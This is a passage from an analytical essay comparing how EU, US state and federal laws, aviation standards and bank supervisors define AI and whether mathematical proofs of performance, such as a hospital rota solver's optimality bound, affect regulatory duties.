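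The European Commission's draft guidelines, published before the Omnibus became law, already take this approach and give two household systems as examples. One helps a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The other adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits, and it is not a safety component because its failure would lead to a cold house or a high bill.

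A provider would have a weak case for using a proof to take the gas optimizer out of the definition. The draft requires the danger from a failure to be more than "a theoretical possibility", so the provider might argue that a proven algorithm cannot fail. But the proof assumes that the sensors and hardware work, and the new text is about what would happen if the system failed.

A proof about the rest of the appliance is more promising. Suppose the optimizer requests a ratio r of air to gas, and a separate controller delivers

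min(r_max, max(r_min, r))

The burner then always receives a ratio between r_min and r_max, whatever the optimizer requests. If every ratio in that range is safe, and the optimizer cannot affect the flame in any other way, the proof shows that an optimizer failure would endanger nobody. The provider could then argue that the optimizer is not a safety component. The controller performs the safety function, but it is probably not an AI system, because it applies one fixed rule written by people.

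None of this helps the provider of the hospital's rota software, which is high-risk because it is used to manage workers. The provider cannot avoid the duties by describing the rota as performance optimization. The new definition can matter for another entry in Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

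### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after a decision that standards and other compliance tools were available, but Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

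The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are still a draft, with a comment deadline of July 23, 2026, and will not be binding even when final. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year.

A system put on the market before the relevant date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. For a private hospital's rota software, updating the solver to a new version would probably not count as a significant change, but replacing it with a neural network almost certainly would.

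## How US laws and bills draw the line

In the EU, the status of the cardiology department's solver depends on whether it infers. Most US laws and bills set their scope by other features, such as how people use the output or how much computing power went into training. The solver falls under some of them and not others, regardless of its proven bound.

### A federal definition with no duties attached

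The solver easily meets the first part of the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, because it makes decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Whether it counts as AI depends on the second part, under which AI systems also turn their perceptions into models through automated analysis and use "model inference" to formulate options.

If this second part only describes how AI systems typically work, the solver counts as AI. If it is a condition, the solver probably fails it, because staff wrote the model. Even a simple queueing formula might meet the condition better than the solver, because clinic software that re-estimates the arrival rate every night automatically turns observations into a model.

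This ambiguity has done little harm, because the Act coordinates federal research and puts no duties on hospitals or software vendors. It would matter much more if a legislator copied the definition into a law that imposes such duties.

In a 2024 memo on federal agencies' own use of AI, the White House budget office used a different statutory definition and excluded systems whose behavior is "defined only by human-defined rules", but it also warned that no system is too simple to count as AI. The exclusion would clearly cover a program that applies a fixed benefit formula. It is unclear whether it would cover a solver, because people write the constraints but the solver produces the rota. The EU's recital 12 raises the same question.

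### Colorado drops the word "infers"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, much like the EU's law. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to June 30. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

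Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1 and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* notes that the new law omits the earlier act's duty of care, mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments, and concentrates on disclosure.

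The new law imposes fewer duties, but its definition covers more methods. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), defined as any technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Solvers, neural networks and a program that divides by 26 all use computation. The two credit scorecards that might have different statuses in the EU have the same status under this law, because its definition doesn't depend on whether a person or a decision tree chose the income ranges.

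Most duties apply only to *covered ADMT*, meaning ADMT that materially influences a *consequential decision*. A consequential decision is about someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

### What the exclusions depend on

The Act excludes 14 technologies by name, plus several kinds of tools and decisions. The table shows how the most relevant exclusions would apply to a solver that assigns hospital shifts.

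| Exclusion | What it depends on | Does it help the solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checking and nine similar technologies | The type of product | Only if a solver is a "calculator" |
| Spreadsheets | They require human analysis and use no machine learning | Only if the rota is made in a spreadsheet |
| Tools that solely summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review | The tool's role | Probably not, because it proposes who works when |
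| Chatbots and similar tools | Nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions, and the terms of use prohibit it | No |
| Low-stakes decisions, including "routine scheduling" | The effect on pay, selection or access | Yes, if the rota has no such effect |
| Narrow procedural tasks | No prediction or inference about a person and no material influence on a consequential decision | Only if the rota has no such influence |

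None of these exclusions depends on reliability, and only the one for spreadsheets mentions a method. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula can qualify, but one that uses machine learning cannot, even with a conformal guarantee. Microsoft Excel's Solver tool can handle small rota problems. If a head nurse used it and analyzed the results herself, the rota could come under the spreadsheet exclusion. A web application with the same constraints and objective could not, although the mathematics and the proof would be identical.

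The word "calculators" is also ambiguous. The 2024 Act's list of technologies did not exempt a product that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new Act has no such condition, so a vendor could argue that any program that evaluates a fixed formula is a calculator, including Robodebt's averaging, regardless of what depends on the result. The law applies to anything that "uses computation", and this reading would exempt most of it, so a court would probably limit the word to general-purpose calculating tools.

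Other exemptions depend on who already supervises the user or the product. The Act exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration from its main duties, and treats insurers as compliant if a separate Colorado law governs their algorithms. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA are also exempt, except for employment decisions such as staff rotas. If a Colorado hospital ranked its patients with a formula like the UK's liver score, it would only have to give them a general notice that it uses such technology.

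### When a rota affects pay

Routine scheduling is excluded only if the schedule does not materially influence matters such as selection or compensation. The cardiology rota would normally qualify for this exclusion if the physicians are salaried and share night duties without extra pay.

It's different for staff paid by the hour. Suppose a nurse earns $45 an hour and usually works 36 hours a week, but the solver's new rota gives her 24. She loses $540 a week. The law is about what happens to each person, but the proven gap covers only the department's total score, so it doesn't protect her. If the ceiling on that score is 1,000 and her usual hours are worth five points, a rota that cuts them can still score 995, which is within 0.5% of the best possible.

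This focus on individuals also leaves gaps. Colorado's definition would probably not have covered Boston's timetable software, which set start times for whole schools and so arguably made no decision "concerning an individual", although it would have disrupted thousands of families.

### How much influence is enough

Under the Act, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a *de minimis* (trivially small) factor and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, [or] classifying". The attorney general may clarify this by rule. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two readings. The first would exclude only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor. The second might exclude a factor if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

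Suppose an employer weights an automated score at 10% and its own interviews at 90%. The score could easily decide between two closely matched candidates, so it would count under the first reading. Under the second, the employer could argue that the score does not count.

The department chose the second reading in its October draft, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, but they are not yet final, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter.

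The rules presume material influence if the technology produces an output such as a score or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output before or while deciding. A rota that a head nurse looks at before approving it would therefore be presumed to influence her decision. The hospital could rebut the presumption with evidence that she independently analyzed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. According to Staney, evidence that the employer departed from the output also helps.

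A proof of optimality doesn't help the hospital here and may even weaken its case, because a head nurse who knows that a rota is within 3% of the best possible score has less reason to look at anything else. If she approves a month of shifts in five minutes because the software labels them optimal, the software has influenced the decision.

### A request to exempt deterministic tools

The US Chamber of Commerce wants a different boundary. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, asks Colorado to confirm that tools applying "deterministic, pre-set human criteria" are not covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), because they "exercise no discretion of their own". Crenshaw's examples are threshold-based eligibility checks and if-then cutoff rules.

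This would be an exemption by method, like the one for proven algorithms, but it requires no proof that the criteria are lawful or sensible, or even that the program applies them correctly. It has some merit. If a college rejects every applicant whose grades fall below a published cutoff, people made the decision when they set the cutoff, and the software only compares two numbers. Applicants can check the result themselves, and a required explanation of the software's role would tell them little new.

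But Robodebt also applied, without discretion, criteria that people had set in advance. The Chamber's test would exempt such a system even though the people affected couldn't see the averaging. The test would also be as easy to exploit as the EU's definition, because a trained decision tree is a list of if-then rules that a lender could adopt as policy and call human criteria.

It is unclear whether the Chamber's test would include a solver. People set its constraints and objective, but these often allow more than one solution. If two nurses are interchangeable in the model and either could work on Christmas Eve, both rotas have the same score, and which one the solver returns may depend on the order in which a secretary typed the names. With a tolerance of 3%, the solver can also stop at the first rota it finds within that margin, although others within it would treat particular nurses very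 differently. The optimality proof is equally valid for all of them, so it doesn't show why one nurse got the shift.

### Where a proof could help in Colorado

Developers of covered ADMT must give deployers documentation that includes the technology's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. A solver has no training data, and the assumptions in its proof of performance are a good starting point for listing its limitations, as they are for the EU's technical documentation.

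After an adverse outcome, such as a material cut in pay, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have the decision reviewed by someone who "does not default to the system output". According to Staney, the adopted rules require the deployer to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without help from AI. If the secretary had entered a half-time physician as full time, the physician could ask to have that error corrected, whereas the solver's bound could not reveal it.

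The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required specific reasons for an adverse outcome and treated a reference to the deployer's "internal standards or policies" as insufficient. By that standard, telling the nurse who lost 12 hours that the rota was optimal would not be enough.

With an optimization model, the hospital can add a constraint that gives her 36 hours and run the solver again. If no rota meets all the constraints, the solver can prove it, and the hospital can look for the rules that conflict. If one does, comparing the two runs shows roughly how much the department's score would fall. This explanation is more precise than most neural networks could offer, but the hospital would still have to say why the difference in score mattered more than her hours.

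Neither the proof nor compliance with the Act is a defense to a discrimination claim. The Colorado General Assembly states that using automated decision-making technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any obligation under other law.

### The law is still in dispute

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company must usually get 60 days to fix it before enforcement begins.

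xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging Colorado's AI law in court, and Staney reports that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Lowenstein Sandler also points to a Trump administration executive order that challenges state AI laws. A company that deploys a solver in Colorado should prepare for January 1, but the law might change again.

### California's test of human involvement

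California's ADMT rules, adopted under its consumer privacy law, also apply from January 1, 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Like Colorado's definition, this one applies whatever method the software uses, but the software must play a much larger role in the decision. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) cited California's test when it urged Colorado to raise its threshold.

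Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that software substantially replaces a human decision if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- They know how to interpret and use the output.
- They review and analyze it along with any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision.

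A hospital in California could therefore take its solver out of the definition by having a qualified head nurse properly review each rota. In Colorado, the same review would only help the hospital rebut a presumption. Training on A, P and δ would help the nurse meet the first of California's conditions, since a nurse who thinks "within 3% of optimal" means the wards are fully staffed doesn't know how to interpret the output.

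Many hospitals don't need this argument, because California's privacy law generally covers only for-profit businesses. To be covered, a business must also have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's Act has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits.

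California's rules probably cover a rota that nobody reviews, because they count allocating work to employees as a significant decision. The business must then explain the system before using it and normally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. Opting out is awkward here because the solver schedules everyone together. If one physician opted out, a planner could assign that physician's duties by hand and enter them as fixed, and the solver would arrange the rest. The solver's bound would then show only how the result compares with other rotas that contain those fixed duties.

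One exception to the opt-out duty does depend on how well the software works. A business need not offer an opt-out from a system it uses solely to assess applicants' ability to perform, if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A parallel exception covers systems used solely to allocate work or pay. This comes close to partial credit for good performance, which removes the opt-out duty but leaves the notice and the right to information in place.

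The rule doesn't mention proofs, but a solver's proof that each rota follows the mandatory scheduling rules as entered could be part of the evidence for this exception. However, a rota is meant to staff the wards, and a small optimality gap does not guarantee that it will. A business would also have to show that the rotas do not unlawfully discriminate, for instance by comparing the night duties assigned to men and women. A business using a neural network that passed the same checks could qualify for the exception without any proof.

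### Complexity and computing power as boundaries

The AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, would prohibit discrimination by algorithms in consequential decisions and require independent audits. Its coverage depends on both how an algorithm is used and what technique it uses. A *covered algorithm* is a process that makes or facilitates a consequential decision and is derived from machine learning, natural language processing, other AI techniques, or computational techniques of "similar or greater complexity". The Federal Trade Commission could add other processes by rule.

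The rostering software that Meier and colleagues describe generated around a million constraints for some departments, so it would probably be complex enough to be covered. A queueing formula with two inputs would not be, nor would the division calculation in Robodebt unless the Commission added it. Complexity is a reasonable guide to how hard a system is to inspect, but a very simple formula can still harm hundreds of thousands of people.

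Laws on *frontier models*, the largest general-purpose AI systems, mainly address catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, rather than decisions about who gets a loan or a shift. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, also uses thresholds for computing power and revenue.

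These thresholds leave out classical methods without naming them. A solver is not trained at all, but suppose its computation counted anyway. If the cardiology department's computer performs a trillion operations a second, a two-minute run uses

120 · 10¹² = 1.2 · 10¹⁴ operations

The department would have to draw up more than 800 billion monthly rotas to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The anesthesia group's neural network, which has no proof, is also far below it. A frontier model would still be covered even if its developer attached a conformal guarantee to every answer.

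## How standards bodies and sector regulators use proofs

AI laws hardly mention proofs, but aviation has had written rules for them since 2011. In the same year, US bank supervisors issued guidance on statistical and financial models, many of which rest on well-understood mathematics.

### Proofs in place of tests for airborne software

Manufacturers generally follow the DO-178C standard to get airliner software approved. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote it. The standard divides software into five levels according to how serious a failure would be, and gives each level a list of *objectives*, results for which the applicant must supply evidence. Level A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, has 71 objectives. Level D has 26, and Level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, has none.

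Much of the evidence that avionics software meets DO-178C comes from tests. A supplement, DO-333, lets applicants use formal methods instead for some objectives. Applicants may use proofs for only a few objectives or as their main evidence for many. The proofs support specific claims. For example, FAS's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper for avionics developers, covers only claims about the compiled program and refers to the tables of objectives that those claims can satisfy.

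Suppose an autopilot must never command a bank of more than 25 degrees, and one function enforces this limit on a command c:

if c > 25, return 25; if c < −25, return −25; otherwise return c

Testers would try values at and around both limits, whereas a proof covers every number. But computers also use a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false, so if c has this value, the function passes it unchanged to the rest of the autopilot.

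DO-333 requires the applicant to describe and justify every assumption behind a proof, including assumptions about the range of the data and the computer that will run the program. In this case the applicant would have to show that no earlier code can produce "not a number", or add a check for it. The applicant must also show that the formal version of each requirement means the same as the written one.

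The method must be *sound*, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Bounded model checking meets this condition only if the program can't run past the tool's step limit. A tool that uses a sound method can still have bugs, so if nobody independently checks its results, the applicant must also *qualify* the tool under a separate standard, DO-330. NASA funded a two-year study of how to qualify proof tools. The study examined possible gaps in soundness for three categories of tools, simulated the qualification of two tool sets, and looked for ways to reduce the risk when one tool relies on another's results. If a tool writes certificates that a separate program can check, the applicant could probably avoid much of this work by qualifying only the checker, which is usually far smaller.

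Applicants who replace tests with proofs also can't measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that tests have exercised, because a proof doesn't run the code. Testers use this measure partly to find code that no requirement explains. The applicant must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the requirements specify an output for every input, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or superfluous parts. The check on the requirements could have exposed the weak specification of the blood-pressure monitor.

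Applicants must still do some testing no matter how much they prove, because only a test on the actual hardware can show that the program works with it. They must also plan the project, control versions and run quality assurance. The requirements come from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which a proof about the software does not replace.

Authorities and manufacturers were slow to use this option. Airbus had already earned certification credit for formal methods on the A380 under the previous standard, but *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) reports that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Moy (2017) wrote that five years after the adoption of DO-333, nobody had acknowledged using it in a certification project, which he attributed to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. His employer, AdaCore, sells tools for this kind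 of proof, so he had no reason to understate the supplement's use. In 2012, NASA had commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help applicants and authorities. A legislator who gives proofs legal weight should expect to need similar examples.

### Learned components in aircraft

DO-178C relies on tracing every line of code to a written requirement, but nobody can trace a neural network's individual weights this way. Structural coverage is also uninformative for these networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

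EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, therefore proposed a set of additional objectives in a March 2024 concept paper. One of them asks for a formal guarantee, a "quantifiable generalisation bound" on the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. EASA gives this example, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

difference < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

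Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. Suppose d is 10,000, n is 100,000 and δ is 5%. The bound is then about 0.55, so if a network is wrong on 2% of its training examples, the guarantee is only that it will be wrong less than 57% of the time in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples.

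EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models, and accepts bounds derived from test results instead. A standard formula shows that about 20,000 independent test cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complicated the network is. This is also a proof, but nearly all of its value comes from the test data. The proof assumes that flight conditions match test conditions, so EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range the guarantee covers.

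Formal verification has a smaller role so far. EASA calls it "promising" as evidence of robustness, but notes that it seems limited to local evaluations, which cover small regions around particular inputs. EASA also suggests using mixed-integer programming, the method behind the hospital rota, to search for inputs that make a network fail, which engineers could then add to the training data.

EASA expects more from formal methods at a later stage, when engineers convert a trained network to run on aircraft hardware. The applicant must show that changes such as a simpler number format have not damaged the network's required properties, and the agency expects this to require specific techniques such as formal methods. Such a proof would compare the converted network with the original, so any mistakes in the original would carry over, much as CompCert preserves bugs in source code.

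EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings will last. In April 2023 they reported that the methods could provide evidence about stability, robustness and intended behavior, but the tools needed to handle larger models. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that verification can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but nobody has used it to check a network's complete decision policy at every point of a full input grid.

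Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially reject learned components at the two highest levels of criticality, even with a proof, because it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the objectives at those levels. It also rejects any system that continues to learn in operation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network does the work of a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins chose this function because a failure would have little effect (Level D), and they agreed on what evidence would be acceptable.

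Some systems replace an established algorithm with a faster learned approximation. The European Commission's guidelines exclude similar systems from the definition of AI. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, instead applies all of its usual objectives for learned models to these approximations and adds two more. The applicant must document how accurate the original method is, and must identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the approximation introduces.

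Conventional algorithms are mostly outside this guidance because other aviation rules already cover them. EASA wrote in 2024 that certified rule-based algorithms were "not the target", but that it still had to define the boundary. That boundary may be awkward for optimization, since *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slide presentation for the agency, lists "search and optimisation methods" as AI, as the Commission's guidelines do. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper that extends the guidance to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning.

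None of this is binding yet. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA published its first proposed specifications for this purpose in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are also writing an industry standard on machine learning in aircraft, which was still a draft in October, with a target date of December 31 (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

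EASA suggests that an AI tool aviation companies use on the ground may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By this reasoning, a company could let an AI system write the proofs for its software without qualifying that system, provided the company can trust the proof checker and has reviewed the specification.

### International and European AI standards

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A rota solver easily fits this definition. Its definition of inference as reasoning from premises is just as broad, because a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data. A vocabulary imposes no duties, so this breadth makes no practical difference to a hospital until someone borrows a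 definition for a law, as the Commission did when it cited the standard in its guidelines.

ISO/IEC (2023) published a standard specifically about proofs, ISO/IEC 24029-2. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and covers four kinds of property:

- *Stability* means that the output stays the same when the input changes within a chosen region. A skin photograph might keep its label when the lighting varies slightly.
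- *Sensitivity* concerns how much the output changes. A predicted hospital stay might shift by no more than half a day if a blood value is off by 1%.
- *Relevance* concerns which inputs affect the result. The label of a skin photograph should not depend on a ruler at the edge of the picture.
- *Reachability* concerns what happens over many steps, such as whether a controller can ever steer a drone into a forbidden area.

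The standard covers techniques such as solvers and *abstract interpretation*, which calculates with whole ranges of values at once. It helps a buyer ask for a precise property instead of "robustness" in general. But someone still has to choose the region of inputs to check, and an answer that is stable across that region can still be wrong. The standard also covers only neural networks, so it can't be used to assess a solver or queueing model.

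Only the EU's harmonized standards can create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 is not one of them. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is still writing most of these standards. The one already available covers the provider's quality management procedures, so no harmonized standard yet specifies how much weight to give a formal guarantee as evidence of accuracy or robustness. Later standards could do so by naming the properties to prove, the form of the certificate and the tests that remain necessary.

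### Bank models

US bank supervisors regulate models, whether or not anyone calls them AI, because models can be wrong. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 letter SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text.

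The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The 2011 definition did not require complexity, and it also included methods based on mathematical theories. Dropping the word "mathematical" could matter for optimization. A program that picks investments by balancing risk against return still applies financial theory, but one that only assigns tellers to shifts probably no longer counts as a model.

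In a footnote to the guidance, the Federal Reserve excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance omits. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) noted in July that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

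The scope of SR 26-2 therefore differs from the AI Act's definition of an AI system at both ends, although the two overlap in the middle:

| System in a bank | A model under SR 26-2? | An AI system under the EU's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that divides annual income by 26 | No | No |
| Solver that assigns tellers to shifts | Probably not | Unclear |
| Logistic-regression scorecard with ranges chosen by people | Yes, if it is complex enough | Disputed |
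| Neural network that predicts defaults | Yes | Yes |
| Customer-service chatbot based on a large language model | No | Yes |

The guidance is also much weaker than the AI Act. The Federal Reserve considers it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticize a bank merely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

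SR 26-2 describes three parts of *validation*, the process of checking that a model performs as expected. Reviewers examine the model's *conceptual soundness*, including its theory and assumptions. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what happened, and *ongoing monitoring* looks for changes in customers, products or markets that could make the model unreliable. The Federal Reserve wants critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It applies the same principles to models from vendors, even when a vendor keeps the code secret.

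A simple loan model shows why known mathematics is not enough. Suppose a bank has 100 loans, each with a 2% chance of default within a year. If defaults are independent, a textbook formula gives a probability of about 1 in 29,000 for ten or more defaults. Now suppose one year in ten is a recession, when each loan has an 11% chance of default, and the chance is 1% in other years. The average chance of default is still 2%, but the probability of ten or more defaults is about 1 in 15.

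The formula is exact for independent defaults, but no proof about it would reveal that a recession affects all the borrowers at once. Comparing forecasts with outcomes might not reveal this for years either. In normal years the bank would see about one default where the model predicted two, and might decide that the model overestimated the risk. A reviewer who asks why defaults should be independent could find the problem before the first recession.

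The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. For example, a model that estimates average losses well could be a poor guide to how much the bank should hold in reserve for its worst year.

### What a proof earns under each regime

| Regime | Requirement that a proof can help meet | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | Named objectives that applicants would otherwise meet by testing | Tests on the hardware, planning, quality assurance |
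| EASA's guidance on learned components | Robustness, and preserving a network's properties after conversion | Data quality, human factors, monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Stability, sensitivity, relevance or reachability in a chosen region | Evidence that the answers are right |
| Harmonized standards for the AI Act | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| SR 26-2 | Conceptual soundness, though the guidance does not mention proofs | Outcomes analysis and monitoring |

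None of the exemptions in these regimes depends on a method having a proof. DO-178C sets no objectives for Level E software because its failure would not affect safety. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic because it involves no theory that could be wrong, and excludes chatbots because supervisors have not yet decided how to treat them.

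Aviation regulators give proofs the clearest credit, mainly because aviation duties are specific. If an objective is that the compiled program complies with a particular set of requirements, an applicant can prove that it does, and the authority can decide which tests the proof makes unnecessary. SR 26-2 calls for sound judgment from banks instead of listing separate tests, so even a flawless proof cannot replace any particular one. The AI Act falls in between because its duties are separate, but "an appropriate level of accuracy" is too vague to prove until a standard or the provider defines it as a measurable property.

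## Choosing how the law should treat a proven method

Aviation authorities accept proofs in place of certain tests, but neither they nor lawmakers in the EU, Colorado or California exempt a system because it has a proof. The people who come closest to asking for such an exemption want something slightly different, such as a narrower definition of AI or a ban on black boxes, but most of the case for the exemption comes from their arguments.

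### The case for an exemption

A law written for unpredictable systems wastes money when it covers predictable ones, as Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) argue in *How VADER is your AI?*. They checked six legal and policy definitions of AI against examples of what such a definition should include and leave out, and rated five a "critical risk", their worst score. Under the OECD's 2019 definition, for instance, a thermostat and the governor of a steam engine both count as AI because each is a machine that makes decisions affecting its surroundings.

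Bezerra and colleagues would have an AI law cover heuristic optimization but not mathematical optimization. This roughly separates methods without proofs from methods with them, although their reasoning does not rely on proofs. The European Commission's guidelines do nearly the opposite, excluding classical heuristics and listing optimization as an AI technique. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives a legal basis for objecting to an overly broad definition. The EU's treaties limit its laws to what their goals require, so a definition is too broad if it covers cases that need no regulation.

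The usual reply is that a broad definition does little harm if the duties are narrow. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's note on the guidelines, describes the AI Act as "inch wide; mile deep" because its main duties apply only to a few kinds of system. The note adds that the technology in heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That is too optimistic about rota solvers and credit scorecards, whose vendors may need a lawyer to find out whether the law covers them. A clearer scope would remove that cost without an exemption for proven methods.

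A proof is better evidence than testing because it also covers cases that no test has tried. A hospital that produces one rota a week would need 299 faultless rotas, or almost six years of live use, to show that fewer than 1% of its rotas break a rest rule. A solver that enforces the rule as a constraint provides stronger evidence on the first day.

Theodorou comes close to this argument. He writes that a system can't learn to run a network of thousands of satellites by copying people, because they have no good examples to offer, and that a neural network trained on other data may still violate physical or safety limits. He therefore wants optimization at the center of such systems. But he also wants developers to be "obsessed with rigorous real world testing", and he begins with a warning from his own field, a 1989 lecture on Chernobyl and other accidents in which the control engineer Gunter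 Stein told his colleagues that they valued mathematics at the expense of the physical consequences it describes. Testing is still necessary because, although a proof is better evidence for the property proved, only testing provides evidence about what the model leaves out.

A solver is easier to audit than a neural network because an inspector can read its constraints but not the network's weights. Theodorou argues that systems for allocating resources must be interpretable so that people can audit them. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, agree that constraints are generally easier to verify than models with huge numbers of parameters.

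Their interviews with 15 people who build optimization models also show what an audit can miss. A transportation analyst said that "99% of the time", the first model left out something the customer needed. An inspector would not find such an omission just by reading the constraints in the model. Five of the 15 relied on informal "sniff tests", checking whether a solution looked sensible, and one said that clients see optimization as a "magical box". If optimization models really are cheaper to audit, a law can require audits of them at less cost.

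Developers choose black boxes partly because nothing discourages them, and an exemption would give them a reason to choose safer methods. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a strong case that better options exist. For data that fit in a spreadsheet, she writes, models small enough for an index card can be as accurate as deep learning. One of them, 2HELPS2B, adds up points from a critically ill patient's brain measurements to estimate the risk of a seizure, and neurologists can check the sum. Rudin would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model is equally accurate.

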